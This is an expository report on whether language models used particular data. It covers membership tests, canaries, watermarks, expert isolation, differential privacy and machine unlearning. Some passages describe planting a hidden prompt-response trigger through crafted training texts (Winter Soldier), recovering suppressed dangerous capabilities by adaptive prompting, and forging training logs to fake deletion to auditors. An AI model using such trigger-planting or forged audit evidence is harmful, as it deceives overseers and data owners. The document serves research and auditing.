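Another idea is to compare the probability a model assigns to a published text with the probability it assigns to the author's unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list, and that "Leo Osborne" was just as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on Wikipedia but never on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to a version about Leo Osborne, because so many web pages mention Harry Potter. The test would then wrongly indicate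 that the developer had trained on the novels. Publishing the book changed the rest of the training data, so a fair comparison would need an internet in which Rowling had chosen the other name.

This argument is sound for outsiders and commercial models, but step 4 doesn't apply to everyone. The company could fine-tune its model a hundred times without memo 1 and count how many of the resulting models test positive. An auditor who can rerun the training but doesn't trust the company's list of files could do the same. A test with an unknown error rate can still suggest where to investigate.

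The argument does undermine the earlier proposal to compare memo 1 with 999 invented memos. Memo 1 wasn't chosen at random from the thousand, so it might rank first because its style differs from the others. The company could avoid this problem by writing all thousand versions before training and choosing one at random to go into the files.

### Planting evidence in advance

Zhang and colleagues recommend that kind of random draw, using text that has no other purpose. A *canary* is a distinctive string that a data owner plants in order to look for it later. A news site might hide a random nine-digit number in each article's code. To test a model, the owner ranks the real number against the alternatives by their loss, and claims a match only if it is among the top k. If X is the set of equally likely strings, then

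false positive rate ≤ k / |X|

where |X| is the number of strings in X. A model that never saw the number can't favour it except by luck, and only k strings can be in the top k. With a thousand possible strings and k = 10, the false positive rate is at most 1%. This holds for any model and any training method, so nobody has to retrain anything.

The owner must draw the string at random, keep it from influencing other text, and fix k before looking at the result. The guarantee covers only false accusations. A string that appears once among billions of training documents may leave no detectable trace.

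*Copyright traps* are longer invented passages hidden in real works. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) put such passages into books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. Long traps repeated many times were detectable with an AUC of 0.75. Zhang and colleagues point out that traps, as first proposed, give no guaranteed limit on the false positive rate. However, an owner who drew each trap at random from a larger set could use the rank test. Developers can also easily remove repeated passages as duplicates. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests making each copy slightly different, but acknowledges that a determined developer could still remove them.

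**Watermarking** spreads the signal across the whole text. In one version, the owner uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then rewrites the text to use more green ones. A model trained on this text also tends to use slightly more green words, while a model that never saw it should use them only as often as chance predicts. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) detected watermarked fine-tuning data from a model's outputs alone, even when only about half the data was watermarked.

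The owner sets the false positive rate by choosing a threshold. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) used a false positive rate of 1% and detected 73.4% of cases on a model with 7 billion weights, at an injection rate of 10%. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds that the model used the data by about 73, which the paper describes as strong evidence. But if only one in a thousand of the models tested had used the data, a positive result would be right about 7% of the time.

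In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) taught a model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training data. They chose both at random, then used an existing model to write texts whose combined gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the secret pair. Training on these texts changes the weights much as training on the pair would. Preventing the model from repeating its training data wouldn't block the response, because the response was never in that data.

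To test a model, the owner enters the secret prompt and counts how many tokens of the response are among the model's top 20 predictions for their position. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a model that had never seen the data would get each token right with probability 20/49,136, or about 0.04%. For a response of five tokens, the chance of getting at least two right is about 1.7 in a million. This calculation gives an exact false positive rate for any result, provided the owner can show that the secret was fixed before anyone queried the model.

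Bouaziz and colleagues needed to plant less than 0.005% of the training tokens. For a model with 1.4 billion weights, the probability of getting the result by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵, and further training on clean data did not remove the response. But the planted texts look like gibberish, so an ordinary quality filter can catch them. The guarantee may also fail if the developer divides text into tokens differently. Like canaries and watermarks, the method can't protect data that its owner has already released.

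A negative result proves much less. *Training Witnesses* (2026) notes that statistical tests can usually show that a model used some data, but not that it didn't. For example, a developer's filter might remove the gibberish and keep the real files. Anyone who uses such tests to audit deletion has the same problem.

### Paraphrases and near-copies of memo 1

All these tests assume that "Was memo 1 in the training set?" has a definite answer. It does for that exact file, but not for the information in it. In each case in the table, the model trained on only one version of the memo. The last column gives expected results for a test on memo 1, not measured ones.

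| What the model trained on | Exact text of memo 1? | Contains the launch date? | Likely test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo 1 | Yes | Yes | Member, if it left enough of a trace |
| The same text forwarded with a new greeting | No | Yes | Member |
| A paraphrase in a colleague's email | No | Yes | Non-member |
| Memo 1 with the date blacked out | No | No | Member |

In the last two rows, the test's result for the exact file has little to do with whether the secret was in the training data. The test is negative for the paraphrase, even though the paraphrase included the date, and positive for the redacted memo, which did not.

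Duan and colleagues tested part of this by editing texts that a model had trained on. At a threshold where the loss attack flagged 10% of real non-members as members, it flagged none of the texts with even one token swapped for a random one, and at most 2.5% of those with 5% of their tokens replaced by words of similar meaning. The attack was therefore less likely to flag these lightly edited members than text the model had never seen. One of their examples is a company's plan to launch a product in a certain quarter, which is just as sensitive when reworded.

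Non-members are also hard to define, because they can share text with the training data. In Duan and colleagues' test data, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in supposedly unseen Wikipedia articles appeared in the training data, as did 76.9% of those in supposedly unseen code. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) accordingly calls exact membership "a blurred target".

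The two B memos are a problem even for LiRA. Suppose its score measured only how well a model predicts the launch date, and training on either memo is enough for a model to predict it. Every comparison model trained on memo 1 would predict the date, but so would the half of the others that trained on memo 2. Finding that the suspect model predicts the date would then only double the odds that it trained on memo 1, however many comparison models the company used. As with influence, the company would do better to test all the files that contain the date as one group.

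Even proof that a file was in the training set wouldn't show which answers it influenced, or that the model could reproduce it verbatim. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 members that LiRA had correctly identified. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

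## Isolation and bounded influence: limits set before training

Tests can rarely show that a model did not use certain data. If a company wants to promise that staff cleared only for project A will learn nothing from project B's files, it therefore has to arrange this before training. It can train separate weights on each project's data and switch off the ones a user isn't cleared for. Or it can use differential privacy, which trains the same weights on every record but limits how much any one record can change the result.

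### Noninterference with an access list

The strict rule for a jointly trained model is that only people cleared for all its data may use it, so each group needs its own model. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, by Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, instead makes the user's clearance an input to a single model. Let the training data D consist of security domains d₁ to dₘ, and let a be the list of domains that a user may read. M_D(a, x) stands for the probabilities of all possible answers to question x, from a model that trained on D and runs with access list a. The model has noninterference for a if

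M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x)

for every question x and every two datasets D and D′ that agree on the domains in a. The company could rewrite every file outside the list and retrain, and the user would still get every answer with the same probability. The condition also covers when the model stops writing, so the length of an answer can't reveal anything either.

A model trained only on public data meets this condition, but it is no use for questions about project A. A separate model for each access list meets it too, but m domains have up to 2ᵐ possible lists. Tiwari and colleagues need only m small modules:

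1. The developer takes a model pretrained on public data and freezes its weights.
2. For each domain, the developer trains a small set of added weights, called an *expert*, on that domain's files alone.
3. When a question arrives, the software rules out the experts that the user has no clearance for and picks the few most relevant of the rest, normally three. This step is called *gating*.
4. The software runs the chosen experts and combines their predictions.

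Like the experts, the gating and combining steps must not use forbidden data. In one version of the gate, the user states which project the question is about. In another, the software turns the start of the user's text into a list of 768 numbers that roughly represents its meaning, and compares it with a similar list for each permitted domain. This version gives some preference to domains with more training data, but it calculates each domain's share from the permitted domains only, because a share of the whole collection would depend on the size of B's files.

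The software combines the experts' predictions, giving more weight to experts that predicted the preceding text more accurately. If A's expert gave that text three times the probability that another permitted expert gave it, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If they then give probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 to "June" as the next word, the combined probability is 0.35.

### Why an ordinary router leaks

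Many large models already have experts, in a design called a *mixture of experts*, but developers use them to save computation. A component called a router scores the experts for each token, and developers normally train it together with the experts on all the data. Switching off B's expert in such a model leaves B's influence on the router in place.

Suppose B's files mention a supplier called Halden hundreds of times. The router learns to send text about Halden to B's expert and away from A's. B's expert is switched off for an employee cleared only for A, but when that employee types "Halden", the router still gives A's expert an unusually low weight compared with the public one, which changes the answer. The employee might work out which supplier B uses by trying several names. This is an implicit flow, because B's files affect the answer only through how the router weights the permitted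 experts.

One of the gates that Tiwari and colleagues propose has a milder form of this problem. To speed up the search, it groups all the domains into clusters by similarity in advance, then searches only the cluster nearest to the question. They recalculate each cluster's centre from the permitted domains, but cluster membership still depends on the forbidden ones. A change to B's files could therefore change which domains share a cluster with A, and so which experts answer. Strictly, this breaks their own definition. The gate that compares the question with every permitted domain avoids the problem and caused no noticeable delay with up to tens of thousands of domains.

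### Accuracy and overhead

Tiwari and colleagues tested the design on GPT-2, using 50 Reddit forums as the security domains and 500 randomly generated access lists. With access to one forum, the model's perplexity was on average 11.5% lower than the public model's. With access to all 50, it was about 38% lower, compared with 48% for a model fine-tuned on all the forums together without isolation. On computer code, with 79 repositories as domains, the reduction was 44% to 62% depending on the programming language, against about 75% without isolation. Isolation therefore reduced the benefit of fine-tuning by between a sixth and two fifths.

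Most of the benefit remained even when the user had no access to the forum a test passage came from, provided they could read enough others. This suggests that the experts learned a lot about how people write on Reddit in general. A company that wants its model to know particular facts from A's files can't assume that these perplexity figures measure such knowledge.

The design added at most 1.9% to the time to answer, and 13% to the memory used on each processor. But three processors ran the three experts side by side, so each answer took about three times as much hardware. Merging the chosen experts' weights into a single expert avoids the extra hardware but reduces the improvement on Reddit from 38% to 29%.

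### The employee cleared only for A

In the company's model, the employee cleared only for A would use the frozen public model and A's expert, so no change to B's files could affect the answers that employee gets. If the model still gave 14 May as a date to avoid, the date must have come from A's files, public text or chance.

The employee also doesn't get the vague but useful advice to avoid mid-May, and may well schedule the customer trial for the day of B's launch. Isolation blocks everything that depends on B's files, including hints that B's managers would have been happy to share. Someone cleared for both projects would have to warn the employee.

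Isolation also makes it easier to trace an answer given to one of the five people cleared for both projects. The security officer can repeat the question with B's expert switched off. Since B's files shaped nothing else in the model, the second answer comes from the model the company would have had without them. With an ordinary model, this comparison requires a new training run.

### Larger models with removable parts

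*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) combines separately trained experts into a much larger model, with 37 billion weights in total. It is designed to let organisations contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. Each data owner takes a copy of the same public model, freezes it, and trains one expert and that expert's row of the router beside it on private data. Because all the experts learn to work with the same frozen model, they also work reasonably well with each other. To opt out, an owner removes the expert and its row.

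A smaller version with three added experts, for maths, code and educational text, had an average benchmark score of 47.8, compared with 36.9 for the public model. A mixture of experts trained on all the same data together scored 51.5, but used about twice the training computation. With equal computation, and so half the data, it scored 46.3. Keeping the datasets apart therefore did little harm to performance in this test.

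The score of 47.8 includes an optional last step that weakens the isolation. Each owner trains a classifier to find public texts that resemble its private data, and the developer then adjusts all the router's rows together on those texts. A's row could then depend slightly on B's files, because those files influenced the choice of texts and B's expert was running during the adjustment. Removing B's expert later would not undo this. Without the optional step the score was 46.7, so keeping strict isolation would lower the score by about one point.

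An expert can also leak its training data to anyone who holds its weights. Shi and colleagues prompted models with the openings of 10,000 maths documents and counted how many they could recover almost exactly in ten tries. They recovered 1.6% from the maths expert alone, 0.7% from the combined model and 0.1% from a public model not trained on the documents. They recommend differential privacy for owners whose data is private or sensitive.

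In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) build removable parts into the model during pretraining, so that developers can offer knowledge that could help or harm, such as virology, only to trusted users. Their method, GRAM, gives each layer a large shared core and one small module for each restricted subject. Text on a restricted subject always updates that subject's module, and updates the core only some of the time (half the time in their main experiment). Switching off the module should remove most of the model's ability in that subject.

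They compared GRAM with *data filtering*, in which a developer trains a separate model for each group of users without the text forbidden to that group. They scored each method by its compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training after which that model predicted the subject equally well. On a collection of children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on the restricted topics it was meant to keep, and filtering scored 0.96. When both methods were meant to exclude stories about deadlines, GRAM scored 0.61 on those stories and filtering scored 0.65. Even the filtered model did fairly well on them because it had learned ordinary English from the other stories.

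GRAM's results closely matched those of filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, and it produced five versions of a model with the compute needed to train one. It did better than filtering when only half the data had labels. Its average score on excluded subjects, where lower is better, was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering, which treated all unlabelled text as public. Roland and colleagues suggest that once a module has specialised in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes the module instead of the core. This could help a company whose files are badly labelled.

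GRAM doesn't provide noninterference, though. Restricted text updates the shared core directly, and a fact from it could stay there after the module is switched off. Blocking those updates would not be enough, because GRAM also switches on random restricted modules while training on general text. A module that has learned from B's files changes the model's errors on that text, and those errors change the core. B's example spread to the second weight in the same way in the earlier two-weight model. The tests measured whole subjects, so they don't show whether a single launch date would survive in the core.

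Ordinary LoRA adapters, trained on a frozen core that had seen no restricted text, matched GRAM when all the data had labels and only one adapter was on. Performance generally fell when several adapters were on at once, which did not happen with GRAM's modules. Adapters are still safer than GRAM for classified or confidential files, because they keep the restricted text out of the core.

### Models that keep the data but suppress it

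Other designs leave all the knowledge in the weights and try to make some of it harder to use. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) replace a weight matrix W with the product of two matrices, B and A. For each request, the operator chooses a number g, and the model uses only the first g columns of B and the first g rows of A. The lower g is, the fewer calculations the model can perform. By choosing which layers to restrict, they reduced a small model's accuracy on chemistry questions with little effect on other subjects.

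Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, gave each user a different combination of these settings. Their model had 84 adjustable parts with ten levels each, and they searched for combinations that lowered its scores on questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. On questions not used in the search, the biology setting removed 3.8 of the 40.1 percentage points by which the model had exceeded chance, the chemistry setting removed 5.3 of 22.8, and the cybersecurity setting raised accuracy by one point. The chemistry setting had looked three times as effective on the questions used in the search.

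These methods change what the model calculates, unlike training it to refuse or filtering its answers. But Rauba and colleagues warn that users may recover suppressed abilities through adaptive prompting or further fine-tuning. Vanagas and colleagues leave a worst-case guarantee as an open problem. A company could use such a setting as an extra precaution, but could not promise that B's files have no effect on an answer.

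| Design | Where restricted data can have an effect | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Separate experts with a gate that uses only permitted domains | One expert per domain | No effect on answers |
| FlexOlmo without joint router adjustment | One expert and its router row | No effect, as Shi and colleagues describe it |
| FlexOlmo with joint router adjustment | Also the other router rows, slightly | Possibly a small effect |
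| GRAM | One module and the shared core | Much less ability in the subject, but no guarantee |
| Adjustable settings for each user | Any of the weights | Lower accuracy on some questions; the data's effect remains in the weights |

### A limit for each record

Tiwari and colleagues also define a weaker form of noninterference, in which forbidden domains may change the probability of any set of answers by a factor of at most e^ε. Setting ε to 0 gives strict noninterference. They left methods for achieving the weaker form to future work. Differential privacy sets the same kind of limit, but for single records instead of whole domains.

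Let T(D) be the model that a randomised training procedure T produces from data D. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P(T(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(T(D′) is in S) + δ

for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models. When ε and δ are both 0, the record makes no difference to the probability of any result. A larger ε allows a larger difference, and δ is a very small allowance for cases that exceed the limit.

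The model's answers come from the model, so the limit also applies to them and to any test run on it. For ε = 2, the factor e² is about 7.4, so a membership test with a false positive rate of 1% can identify at most about 7.4% of members, however much computation the tester uses. This limit is much stronger evidence than the failure of a particular attack, because it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

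The limit applies across training runs, so a company could still by chance get a model that gives the launch date far more often than average. Training on one memo can make such a model at most 7.4 times as likely as it would be without the memo, apart from δ.

### Clipping and noise

The usual method for training a network this way is *DP-SGD*, which makes two changes to each ordinary training step. It starts by *clipping* every example's gradient, which means shortening it if it is longer than a fixed length C:

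clipped gᵢ = gᵢ × min(1, C / length of gᵢ)

Suppose C is 1 and a memo has a gradient of (6, 8) on two weights. The gradient's length is 10, so clipping reduces it to (0.6, 0.8). A routine email's gradient of (0.3, 0.4) has a length of 0.5, so clipping leaves it unchanged. Clipping sets the same limit on how far each example can push the weights, however unusual its content.

The software then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to every weight's total, and divides by the size of the batch. The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σC. Clipping alone would leave a small but exact trace of the memo, which the noise makes hard to detect. The software also chooses each batch at random, so an observer doesn't know which steps used the memo. A separate calculation adds up the possible leakage over all the steps to give ε and δ.

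In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights that was pretrained entirely in this way. According to the VaultGemma Team's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), each batch had about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and σ was about 0.61. One sequence could therefore push the total by at most C, against noise of about 0.61C in the same direction. If 10,000 sequences pushed the same way, their combined push could be more than 16,000 times as large as the noise. The model can thus learn grammar and common facts while learning very little from any one sequence.

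### Several documents, one secret

VaultGemma's guarantee of ε ≤ 2 applies to one sequence, but a secret may appear in several. *Group privacy* gives the limit for k records. Removing them one at a time changes the probability by a factor of at most e^ε each time, so removing all of them can change it by up to

e^ε × e^ε × … = e^(kε)

With five related documents and ε = 2, this is e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

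Suppose a company trains with ε = 2 for each document, and a model trained without B's launch date would output "14 May" one time in 365. The table shows the highest average probability the guarantee allows for that answer. The calculation ignores δ and assumes each document counts as one record.

| Documents with the date | Largest allowed factor | Highest allowed probability of "14 May" |
|---|---|---|
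| 0 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 7.4 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 55 | 15% |
| 3 | 403 | 99.8% |
| 5 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

(From three documents on, the factor alone would allow more than 100%. The limit then comes from applying the same rule to the probability of any other answer.)

These are upper limits, and a real model would probably give the date much less often. But with three or more documents, the company could no longer promise much. B's 300 files would have a combined ε of 600, which is no protection. To bring that down to 2, the company would have to train with an ε of less than 0.007 for each file, and the noise would leave very little to learn from the files.

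In Google's announcement, also called *VaultGemma* (2025), Sinha and McKenna say that the model essentially doesn't know a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally provide a fact that appears in many. Copies weaken the protection further, because VaultGemma's training data could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counted as a separate record. For a short document that appears seven times, the allowed factor is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million.

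The VaultGemma Team tested about a million randomly chosen training passages and found no memorisation. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi) tested passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a large public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them word for word in one try and 9.8% in five. Gemma 2, a model with two billion weights trained on similar data without differential privacy, completed 10.9% in one try. One passage VaultGemma completed was a long string of random-looking characters, which is hard to explain except as memorisation.

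Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't break the guarantee, because the guarantee was always weak for repeated text. They couldn't check how often each passage appeared in VaultGemma's own training data, and Gemma 2's larger size may explain some of the difference between the two models. But a million random passages contain few of the repeated ones that models are most likely to memorise, so a company should test those separately before relying on a result of zero.

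### What the noise costs

VaultGemma scores far below a recent model of the same size and about as well as GPT-2, a model from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Recalling facts (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

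Differential privacy may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma uses an older design than Gemma 3. But the especially large drop in recalling facts is to be expected, since many facts appear in only a few documents.

A year later, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, studied this effect more directly. They fine-tuned a model with 6 billion weights on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including some about AI products that did not exist when the model was pretrained. They then asked it to write articles on those subjects and measured the share of its statements that the real articles supported.

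| Training | Supported statements about AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 16 | 33.8% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 8 | 31.6% |
| No fine-tuning | 32.9% |

At ε = 8, the model was no more accurate on these subjects than if it had never trained on the articles. The differences were small, and the one between ordinary fine-tuning and ε = 16 was not statistically significant when averaged by subject. But human raters saw a larger gap. Among the better articles, they found support for 54% of the ordinary model's statements and 32% of the private model's at ε = 16.

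The private models also tended to replace facts they had not learned with false ones. This did not show up in perplexity, which was often lower for the private model even when its articles were less accurate. In a separate experiment, Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact had to appear several times before a private model learned it. With stricter limits, the model did not learn even the most frequent facts they tested.

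A company that fine-tuned on B's files with a strict limit would have the same difficulty. The training method limits secrets and useful but rare facts alike, so B's own staff would probably not get the launch date from the model either, and might get a wrong one. Isolation works much better here, because B's expert can learn as much as possible from B's files without affecting anyone else's answers.

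### Files on the wrong side of the boundary

Isolation depends on correct labels. Suppose someone who works on both projects sends the A team an email saying that B launches on 14 May, and the email ends up in A's folder. A's expert trains on it and can then give the date to anyone cleared for A. The model still satisfies noninterference, because the definition covers B's folder, not copies of its information stored elsewhere. Nothing in the model's design would alert the officer to the mistake.

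The company could search A's files for B's code name and launch date before training, but this would miss indirect mentions. It could also train A's expert with differential privacy, as Shi and colleagues suggest for sensitive data. At ε = 2, one stray email could raise the average probability of the date to at most 2%. But the expert would also be worse at recalling rare facts from A's own project, so differential privacy is sensible only if stray files are common or very damaging.

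### Lessons that need both projects

Separate training also loses some of what a model could learn from several domains together. For example, A's files might give the date of a trade fair, and B's files might say that the launch is 30 days later. A jointly trained model might combine these facts to work out the launch date. Separate experts would each have learned only one of them, and averaging their next-word predictions is unlikely to produce the right date, so even an employee cleared for both projects might not get a useful answer. Putting both documents into the prompt would work better.

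This is a serious drawback for an intelligence agency that wants its model to find patterns across compartments. The agency could train a joint expert for people cleared for several compartments, but it would need a separate one for each combination it wanted to cover. The tests so far don't show how much performance the agency would lose through isolation, because averages over benchmarks and Reddit forums don't measure whether a model can connect facts from different domains.

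### Thousands of small domains

Every distinct access list needs its own domain. A file that only the A and B teams can read belongs in neither project's expert. The number of experts therefore depends on how many different lists are in use, which may be large in an organisation that sets permissions one file at a time. Choosing between experts adds little time, even with 10,000 domains. A harder problem is that a domain with only a few files gives its expert very little to learn from.

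For a service with millions of users, Tiwari and colleagues accept that one expert per person would be too expensive and recommend differential privacy instead. The developer can treat everything from one person, such as all the notes in a patient's hospital file, as a single record. This removes the problem of repeated documents from the same source. The limit would still not cover the patient's diagnosis if it also appeared in three relatives' files, because the training software would count those as other people's records.

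## Deletion: what it takes to remove data from a model

Isolation and differential privacy only help if a company sets them up before training. Suppose the company has already fine-tuned one model on both projects' files, and B's managers now want to delete from it the two memos that contain the launch date. The memos are the *forget set*, and the rest of the training data is the *retain set*. The *retrained reference* is a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. *Unlearning* means changing the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the forget set.

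### Four things people call deletion

The company can erase the memos from its file servers. This keeps them out of future models but doesn't change the weights of the current one. Shi Zenglin, a professor at Hefei University of Technology, told the reporter 王 (2026, *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？*) that deleting a chat log removes the conversation the app had saved, but a model that has already learned to connect a person with a birthday may give the same date in a new conversation.

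Alternatively, the company can retrain the model without the memos, which researchers call *exact unlearning*. Training is random, so Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, define success by the probabilities of different results. A deletion procedure is exact if

P(unlearned model is in S) = P(retrained reference is in S)

for every set S of possible models. Retraining from scratch meets this condition automatically, because it produces the retrained reference itself. Differential privacy doesn't meet it, since it limits each record's contribution without reducing it to zero.

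*Certified unlearning* allows a limited difference from the reference. In the definition used by Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, a procedure is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every forget set and every S,

P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(reference is in S) + δ

P(reference is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model is in S) + δ

The formula resembles that of differential privacy, but it compares the unlearned model with one that never trained on any of the forget set, so the limit doesn't weaken as the forget set grows. Suppose ε is 0.5, δ is 0, and retrained models would give "14 May" by chance one time in 365. Unlearned models can then give it at most 0.45% of the time on average, whether the company deleted two memos or two hundred. The comparison model may be trained with a somewhat different procedure from the company's own, as long as it trains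 only on the retain set.

Finally, the company can train the model not to reveal the date. Shi's group replaces the answers in the private data with refusals such as "I don't know" and fine-tunes the model on them. It then drops the changes that conflict most with what the model should keep, and merges the rest into the model. Shi acknowledges that a model that says "I don't know" may only have learned to refuse. The group therefore also tried leading questions, and reports that with these the model was less likely to repeat the details accurately than before.

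| What the company does | What the model may still hold | What would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Erases the stored memos | Everything it learned from them | Storage records |
| Retrains without them | Whatever other files supply | Evidence of which files the training used |
| Uses a certified method | Also a limited trace of the memos | A proof for the method, and evidence that the company followed it |
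| Trains the model not to reveal the date | Possibly everything | Tests, which can reveal failures but can't rule them out |

### Retraining only part of the model

An approach that takes less computation is to record how each file changed the weights during training and subtract those changes later. The two-weight model shows why this goes wrong. B's example moved the weights by (1, 0), and training ended at (1.5, 0.75). Subtracting the change gives (0.5, 0.75), but the retrained reference has weights of (1, 1). For the input (1, 0), the output should be 1, but it is 1.5 before the subtraction and 0.5 after it, so the error is just as large. Subtraction removes the direct effect of B's example but leaves its effect on what the model learned from the public data.

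Bourtoule and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting in advance how much of the training a file can affect. Their method is called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

1. Divide the training data into separate *shards* and train one model on each.
2. Divide each shard into *slices*, add them to the training one at a time, and save a checkpoint before each new slice.
3. To answer a question, combine the models' answers, for example by a vote.
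4. To delete a file, return to the checkpoint from before its slice and retrain that one model from there without it.

If the company splits 10,000 files into 20 shards of 50 slices, each slice holds ten files. If memo 1 is in slice 41 of its shard, the company repeats only the last ten training stages for one of the twenty models.

The speed-up shrinks as deletion requests accumulate, because the requests soon affect most of the shards. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues handled 8 deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as retraining from scratch, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number photos 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder collection of photos, handling 39 deletions was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a pretrained model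 reduced the accuracy loss on such tasks to about two points.

These models were classifiers, which can easily vote on a label. A company that did the same with a language model would have to run twenty models for every answer. Training a separate expert for each project is a more practical version of the idea, because the company can delete everything from project B by removing its expert.

If the company has one jointly trained model, it can *rewind* to a checkpoint from before training first used the memos and resume training on the retain set. It has to repeat about 100 steps if training used the memos only at step 900 of 1,000, but nearly all the steps if training used them at step 10. Training that makes several passes over the files uses every file early on, so rewinding saves little. Rewinding is also exact only if the forget set didn't influence the choice of the other data or of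 the checkpoint.

### The same weights from different data

An auditor might hope to check a deletion by inspecting the finished weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that this can't work:

1. Many unlearning methods aim for weights that training without the forget set could have produced.
2. A training step depends on its batch only through the average gradient, and different batches can have nearly the same average.
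3. The model's owner can therefore look for a replacement for each batch that contained a forgotten file, chosen so that the step comes out almost the same.
4. The existing weights are then ones that training without the forgotten files could have produced.
5. By this definition, the model has already unlearned the files, although nobody has changed it.

In the single-weight model trained on 2, 4, 6 and 8, for example, a batch of 2 and 8 has exactly the same average gradient as a batch of 4 and 6, θ − 5. If someone asks the company to delete the 8, the company can rewrite its training log so that every step on 2 and 8 appears as a step on 4 and 6. Every checkpoint in the log is still genuine, and an auditor who repeats any step gets the weight recorded in the log.

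Thudi and colleagues call this *forging* and have shown that it is possible with standard models and datasets. The replacement batches don't have to match perfectly, because an auditor has to tolerate the small differences in weights that come from repeating a step on different hardware. If memo 2 were an exact copy of memo 1, the company could skip the search and write "memo 2" in the log wherever it had used memo 1.

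The argument is convincing against anyone who offers a set of weights, or a log of checkpoints, as proof of deletion. It is weaker against definitions that compare probabilities, such as exact and certified unlearning. Thudi and colleagues reply that an owner could also match the probabilities by choosing the replacement batches with suitable frequencies. But the owner would then be using a different training procedure from the one the company said it would use, and these definitions are about procedures. The weights can also still be evidence against a company. If the model still reproduces a page of memo 1, a security officer has good reason to reject the claim that the memo has been removed, even if other data could in theory have led to the same weights.

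Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can support a deletion claim only by giving outsiders evidence that it correctly followed a procedure that removes a file's effect. They suggest verifiable computation, in which a cryptographic proof shows that a particular program ran on particular data. A simpler option is for an auditor to fix the list of retained files beforehand and watch the retraining. In both cases, someone still has to check that none of the retained files contains the date.

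### Measuring how far a method falls short

An auditor who can run a training and deletion procedure many times can also test whether it meets a claimed ε. Sarmasarkar and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Divide some of the data into batches. For each run, pick half of the batches at random, train on them together with the retain set, and then apply the deletion procedure to them.
2. Using only the unlearned model and some details of how training began, guess which batches the run had used.
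3. Repeat this and count how many guesses were right.

If deletion were perfect, the guesses would be right half the time. A higher success rate sets a minimum for ε. In the simplest case, δ is 0 and the auditor has to choose between two equally likely forget sets. The unlearned models from each are within a factor of e^ε of the same reference, so they are within a factor of e^(2ε) of each other. The auditor can then be right with a probability of at most

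e^(2ε) / (1 + e^(2ε))

If the auditor is right 90% of the time, e^(2ε) must be at least 9, so ε is at least 1.1. The full test has the auditor guess about many batches at once. It also accounts for the limited number of runs, so the minimum it reports for ε is too high at most 5% of the time.

On a small image classifier, methods without proofs did badly when the forget set was a random sample of images. The minimum ε was 81.5 for further training on the retain set alone and 79.5 for gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the forget set. Values this high rule out any useful guarantee, because e^80 has 35 digits. On a small language model trained on Shakespeare's plays, the minimum ε for such methods was much lower, between 0.17 and about 16.

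The highest figure, 142.5, came from a method that shifts the weights by an estimate much like an influence function's, then adds noise. The method's proof covers only convex losses. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so a company that relied on the proof without checking this condition would have had an invalid certificate.

Two methods whose proofs do cover neural networks gave minimums at or near zero for meaningful guarantees. *Model clipping* trains on the retain set while keeping the weights within a fixed range and adding noise at every step. The fixed range limits the distance between a model that saw the forget set and one that didn't, and the noise hides the distance that remains. Any later training uses only the retain set, so it can't bring the lost information back. *Rewind-to-delete* returns to an earlier checkpoint, trains from there on the retain set, and adds noise at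 the end. Training on the retain set alone adds no such noise to hide what the model still holds from the deleted images.

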